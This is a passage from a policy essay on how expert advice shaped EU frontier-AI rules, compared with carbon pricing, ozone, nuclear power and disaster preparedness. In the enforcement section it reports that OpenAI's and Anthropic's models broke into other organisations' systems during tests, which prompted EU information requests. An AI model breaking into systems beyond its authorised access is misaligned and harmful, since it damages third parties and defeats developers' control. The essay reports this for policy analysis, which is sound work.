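In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews and lobby papers. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules on advanced AI, according to Euronews (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

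Ten days before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, made the more specific charge that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Late access is especially valuable because other participants have no further draft to comment on. The campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman that consultancies supporting the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

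The Commission publicly defends the process by pointing to its breadth. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes a text by 13 independent experts with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including campaign groups and academics. The campaigners said in June that the Commission had not responded to them about the consultancies, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The number of participants doesn't answer a complaint about access, since a hundred written comments may matter less than an afternoon with the chairs. A better defence of the workshops is that providers are invited under the Act to help draw up the codes, and that they know best what a test involves.

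Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that providers had "obtained important concessions" but that legislators had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026, but its AI Office can now demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. Officials prefer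 to start with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice".

The AI Office moved to formal requests for information within weeks, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more reliable, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and probably saw the letters. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, as saying that about ten developers of the most advanced models received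 questions on safety and about 20 companies received them on copyright. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The AI Office also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate models.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models that a provider places on the EU market, and the companies were still testing these models. Signatories to the code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act's scope.

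The chairs had no power over resources either. When they published the code, they asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team carrying out the Act to 200. In July 2026 the office gained 38 staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Commission did follow some of their other advice, including opening a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The chairs had written the chapter for only five to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might soon cross the 10^25 threshold. Officials have so far sent safety questions to about ten companies, which is within the range the chairs had planned for.

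### The duties that the EU postponed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but left the duties on general-purpose models in force. The high-risk rules apply to particular uses, such as hiring software, whichever model the software runs on. Rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

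The companies that had asked for a two-year delay therefore got 16 months for most high-risk uses and no delay for frontier models. This is almost the reverse of what Germany, France and Italy wanted in 2023, which was to regulate applications and leave models alone. The code may be part of the reason. Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that the high-risk rules rely on, whereas the 13 experts finished the code in about nine months, so companies lost one of the best practical arguments for delaying the rules on frontier models.

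The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The ban followed a scandal over such images from Musk's chatbot Grok, which fits the forecast about visible harms. Under the same forecast, laws on catastrophic risk would come later, but the EU imposed its catastrophic-risk duties first.

### Whether the pen made a difference

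Having experts draft the text kept its technical duties closer to expert advice. The experts in Brussels added outside evaluation and kept it in, whereas California's legislators dropped their audit clause. The experts also covered near misses, which SB 53 largely leaves out. Still, the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft drew largely on what companies already did, which roughly matches the second forecast.

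The drafters still had to bargain, because they needed companies to sign. Suppose there are 12 developers, and a company that refuses to sign achieves 3 points of safety by complying in its own way. Four companies would sign a strict code worth 10 points per signatory, for a total of 64 points across all 12. Eleven would sign a softer code worth 7 points per signatory, for a total of 80. Drafters who cared only about safety would choose the softer code, even if no lobbyist had persuaded them. Companies that can refuse to sign therefore have a power much like a governor's veto.

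This bargaining is in one respect easier to follow than a legislature's, because anyone can compare the published drafts. But nobody voted on the changes, and the experts published nothing like the California committee's analyses, which set opponents' letters beside the amendments. Capture would therefore be harder to prove or disprove in the EU than in California.

The experts also had to make value judgments. They left discrimination off the compulsory list, which was as much a political choice as a technical one. They did not set an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, which was reasonable because expertise cannot settle that question. Instead, each developer defines its own risk tiers and decides whether its model passes, though the AI Office can challenge the result. Companies therefore make the initial decision, rather than elected governments. The chairs have suggested reviewing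 the code about every two years. If the Commission published each provider's requests alongside the next draft, outsiders could at least see which concessions the companies had sought.

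## Carbon pricing, ozone, nuclear power and disaster preparedness

Nobody can yet say how well California's or Europe's frontier AI rules work, because the authorities have barely begun to enforce them. Carbon pricing, ozone protection, nuclear power and disaster preparedness have much longer records of what happened to expert advice.

### Carbon pricing

Economists have long advised governments to put a price on carbon emissions. A government can tax each tonne or use cap-and-trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell allowances to emit. Either way, companies cut emissions wherever cutting costs less than the price. The Climate Leadership Council's *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends*, published in January 2019, calls for a carbon tax that rises every year, replaces less efficient regulations and returns all its revenue to Americans in equal rebates. The original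 signatories include 28 Nobel laureates, and *Taxing Away the Problem* (Harnish, 2019) reports that more than 3,500 economists signed in all.

Even this advice mixed facts with values. Kaufman (2019), in *Leading Economists Offer 5 Carbon Tax Recommendations*, judged that three and a half of the five recommendations were basic principles of economics. The rest involved value judgments that economics can't settle, such as whether equal rebates are fairer than lower income taxes.

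Congress had come close to pricing carbon ten years earlier. The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 would have set up a cap-and-trade system. President Obama had proposed auctioning all the allowances. The bill's sponsors planned to give away 85 per cent in the first year and auction the rest, according to Scientific American's *How Should the U.S. Apportion the Right to Pollute?* Under Waxman and Markey's *Proposed Allowance Allocation* (2009), the electricity sector alone would have received 35 per cent of the allowances, enough to cover 90 per cent of the utilities' emissions at the time.

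This giveaway did less damage to the economists' plan than it seems to. If an allowance sells for $20, a power company that cuts its emissions by a tonne can sell one more allowance and gain $20, whether it bought that allowance or got it free. The cap on total emissions also stays the same, but the giveaway changes who gets the money. CBPP's *Senate Can Strengthen Climate Legislation by Reducing Corporate Welfare* cites an official estimate that households would have received about 31 per cent of the allowances' value in 2020.

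One part of the giveaway, the free allowances for local utilities, did raise the cost of the policy. Utilities had to use them to hold down customers' bills, which gave customers less reason to save electricity. The economist Dallas Burtraw told the Senate that other parts of the economy would then have to cut emissions more, at a higher cost, and that a smaller allocation for residential customers alone would have protected poor households and coal-dependent regions. Even so, the EPA estimated that the bill would cost households an average of only $80 to $111 a year, not counting the benefits of slower climate change.

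The House passed the Waxman–Markey bill by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode have tried to measure how much lobbying contributed to its failure. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains that they compared companies' share prices with a prediction market on the bill's chances. If a company's shares fell when the bill looked more likely to pass, investors expected the company to lose from it. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports that the expected winners spent more on lobbying than the expected losers, but the losers lobbied more effectively. Meng and Rode calculate that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 per cent, and they value the resulting expected climate damage at $60 billion. These figures are much less certain than the vote count, because they rely on a modelled estimate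 of the bill's chance without lobbying, which nobody can observe.

Washington State's voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 by about 59 per cent to 41. The economist Yoram Bauman, who led the campaign, had tried to attract conservatives by using the revenue to cut other taxes. Few conservatives were persuaded, and several unions and environmental groups that agreed with him about the danger of climate change opposed the tax or withheld support because they wanted the money spent on clean energy and poorer communities. (Bauman also declined to sign the 2019 statement, though he agreed with most of it, and gave his reasons in Stand-up Economist's *Why I'm Not Signing the Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends*.) Voters rejected a different carbon fee in 2018, after oil companies spent about $30 million against it. State legislators then passed cap-and-trade in 2021, and in 2024 voters refused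 to repeal it by about 62 per cent to 38.

Congress turned from carbon pricing to subsidies. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered about $370 billion for energy and climate, on early estimates, mostly as tax credits. Subsidies usually cost more than carbon pricing per tonne of emissions cut, since taxpayers pay some companies for things they would have done anyway. But many supporters expected the subsidies to last, because new factories in Republican districts would give Republicans a reason to defend them. In July 2025 Congress passed a law that ended the credit for buying electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power. Nearly all Republicans from districts with the new factories voted for it.

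Canada followed the economists' design more closely than the United States did. From 2019 its federal government charged for carbon in fuel and returned about 90 per cent of the revenue to households. Parliament's budget office found that most households got back more than they directly paid. But drivers paid the charge every time they filled the tank, about 17.6 cents a litre by 2024, while the rebate arrived as a bank deposit four times a year. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in 2022 that many Canadians underestimated their rebates, and that telling people the true amount did little to raise support. Mark Carney set the consumer charge to zero in April 2025, soon after becoming prime minister, but kept the carbon price for large industrial emitters.

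Olson's theory would have predicted the reverse, with organised industry avoiding the charge and unorganised drivers paying it. But most drivers had noticed this tax, and an opposition party had campaigned against it for years. Industry also had less reason to object, because large emitters paid only for emissions above a benchmark.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but producers resisted further limits. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

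DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came out in favour of international limits on them in 1986. The usual cynical explanation, which makes DuPont the bootlegger in Yandle's terms, is that it expected to profit from substitutes. These cost several times as much as CFCs, so customers would buy them only if the law stopped every producer from selling CFCs. Unlike an American law, a treaty would also bind DuPont's European rivals.

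The dates suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a written request from three senators to stop making CFCs, saying the science did not justify it. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over populated northern countries too, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase CFCs out. If DuPont had mainly wanted a phase-out for profit, it would have welcomed the senators' request. The prospect of selling substitutes probably made the evidence much easier for the company to accept.

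The original treaty's target of halving CFC use was a diplomatic compromise, agreed before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic hole. The treaty came to follow the science more closely because negotiators had made it easy to tighten. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years, and a two-thirds vote can then bring forward the deadlines for chemicals the treaty already covers, without each country having to ratify the change. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. SB 53, by contrast, has a state department advise on new thresholds but leaves every change to the legislature.

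The advice on ozone worked, and scientists advising the Montreal Protocol's members expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. Some of the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

### Nuclear power

Governments did less on carbon pricing than experts recommended. Critics of American nuclear regulation think officials went too far, but the regulation was based partly on expert advice. Radiation scientists advised regulators to assume that even a tiny dose carries a proportionally tiny risk of cancer. Operators must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", so no dose is clearly low enough for them to stop spending on reductions. Experts still disagree about the assumption. The US National Academies endorsed it in 2006,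 a year after two French academies had questioned it for low doses.

Regulators ignored some advice that would have helped. A large 1975 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about one meltdown every 300 years across some 70 reactors. It also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, a small leak and operator confusion led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified this kind of accident as a major risk, and one early accident is only weak evidence against its overall estimate.

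The NRC then ordered many changes, including to plants still under construction. Such changes are expensive because a company must redo finished work while paying interest on its loans. At 10 per cent interest, each year's delay to a $2 billion project costs $200 million. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that tighter regulation had quadrupled the real cost of a plant. The regulation may also have led to more deaths, since coal plants often supplied the electricity instead, and air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

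There is good evidence that regulation was not the main cause of rising reactor costs. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) traced the costs of American plants over five decades. Between 1976 and 1987, more than half of the increase came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explained only part of it. Some soft costs may have come from regulation, because inspectors' demands create work for supervisors. But two recent reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, built to a design the NRC had approved in advance, finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. The costs of some American rules probably did exceed their benefits, but looser rules alone would not have made reactors cheap.

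Niskanen would attribute the caution of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to its wish for a larger budget. A simpler explanation is that the public holds officials responsible for an accident but hardly ever for a plant that nobody built. Congress tried to reduce this caution in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and reconsider its assumptions about low doses of radiation. The new deadlines make it possible to check whether the NRC works faster, but it will take many years to learn whether plants become cheaper or less safe.

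### Disaster preparedness

Disaster experts advise governments to spend more on flood barriers, evacuation plans and similar precautions, because these cost less than the damage they prevent. Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines whether voters had given politicians a reason to favor relief.

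They combined federal spending and disaster damage in the country's 3,141 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or often floods could not produce the result by itself. Their main estimate for relief was

gain in the president's party's vote share = 0.454 × ln[(new relief + 1) / (old relief + 1)]

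where relief is in dollars per person over the three years before an election, and the gain is in percentage points. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person therefore gains 0.454 × ln(11/2), or about 0.77 points. On average, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no significant effect. Voters also rewarded relief only when the money went directly to individuals, and not when it paid for things like clearing debris.

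Healy and Malhotra estimated how much less disaster damage counties suffered when they had received more preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending reduced later damage by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion over the three years before each of the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections, so this reduction saved $49.4 million. The extra preparedness cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. Measures such as flood barriers also reduce damage in later cycles. Assuming they wear out at 6 per cent a year and future savings are discounted at 4 per cent, each dollar saves about $15 in total.

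Given the standard error on the 0.105, the $15 total could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. It is also an average over past projects, and the next project may return less if officials have already funded the most urgent ones. In 2019 the National Institute of Building Sciences modelled the effects of federal grants and found savings of about $6 per dollar. Both estimates support spending more on preparedness, but $6 is the safer one to rely on.

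*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't care about preventing disasters. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent would do the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention won the governors 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. Many respondents had mentioned prevention before they were asked about it, so they weren't just being agreeable. A second survey in 2023, after interest in Covid-19 had faded, found similar priorities.

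Gilens and colleagues also checked real votes. From 1990 to 2022, voters approved 82 per cent of the state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures put to them at general elections, compared with 75 per cent of those on all subjects. Only 11 were on prevention, so one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73 per cent.

The two studies are compatible because the survey told people what each governor had done, while real voters seldom hear about a flood that a barrier prevented. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model how even fully rational voters re-elect politicians who spend too little on prevention, because voters can't see the politicians' motives. Politicians may also misread voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports that the public is as interested in preparedness as in relief, and Gilens and colleagues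 cite evidence that state legislators think otherwise.

Recent federal policy fits either account. In April 2025 the federal disaster agency, FEMA, cancelled its main preparedness programme, which halted about $3.6 billion for nearly 700 projects. Two thirds of the counties that lost money had voted for Trump, according to CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026). Members of both parties objected, but FEMA reopened the programme only after court orders, with $1 billion in March 2026.

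A disaster can make preparedness popular for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64 per cent of California voters approved a $4.1 billion flood-control measure. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent ranked flood protection first. The two questions differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain the whole drop.

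### Four conditions

| Field | Did experts agree? | Who bore the costs? | Was the harm visible? | Did a large firm gain? | What happened to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon pricing | Largely, on the method | Fossil-fuel firms and every driver | Gradual, hard to trace to one cause | Yes, but the losers lobbied better | Diluted, replaced or repealed |
| Ozone | Increasingly, from 1985 to 1988 | A few chemical producers | Yes, on satellite images | Yes, DuPont | Adopted late, then tightened |
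| Nuclear power | Not on low doses | Utilities and their customers | Yes, after 1979 | No obvious one | Partly ignored, partly taken too far |
| Preparedness | Yes | Taxpayers, thinly spread | Only after a disaster | No obvious one | Underfunded |
| Frontier AI | On testing more than on the size of the risk | A few very rich developers | Break-ins, but no catastrophe | Possibly | Partly enacted |

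The main similarity between regulating frontier AI and regulating ozone-depleting chemicals is that the costs fall on a handful of companies. Those companies can easily organise against regulation. But Canada's carbon charge on drivers shows how fast a government can abandon good advice when voters pay directly, and few voters will ever be billed for an AI audit. Disaster preparedness lost out on funding even though no powerful industry opposed it, so overcoming industry lobbying would not guarantee that governments fund AI safety.

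The break-ins of 2026 gave frontier AI something like a visible harm. They resemble the first reports of the ozone hole more than Three Mile Island, because scientists can study what went wrong before anyone has died. The experience of New Orleans is a reason to doubt that public interest will last.

Frontier AI scores worst on expert agreement and on having a large firm that would gain from regulation. DuPont could sell a substitute that kept refrigerators running, but no AI developer has a safe product that does everything a forbidden model would have done. Anthropic may gain customers from a reputation for safety, and verifiers would gain clients if bills like the FRONTIER Act passed, but these gains are much smaller than a legally protected market for a new chemical. Those expected to gain from Waxman–Markey also outspent their opponents, and the bill still failed.

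These four cases don't show how often expert advice succeeds. If ozone counts as the only success, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 81 per cent, even with a random sample of four. And this sample is far from random, because people remember the triumphs and the famous failures, and rarely write histories of advice that a legislature quietly adopted or never heard.
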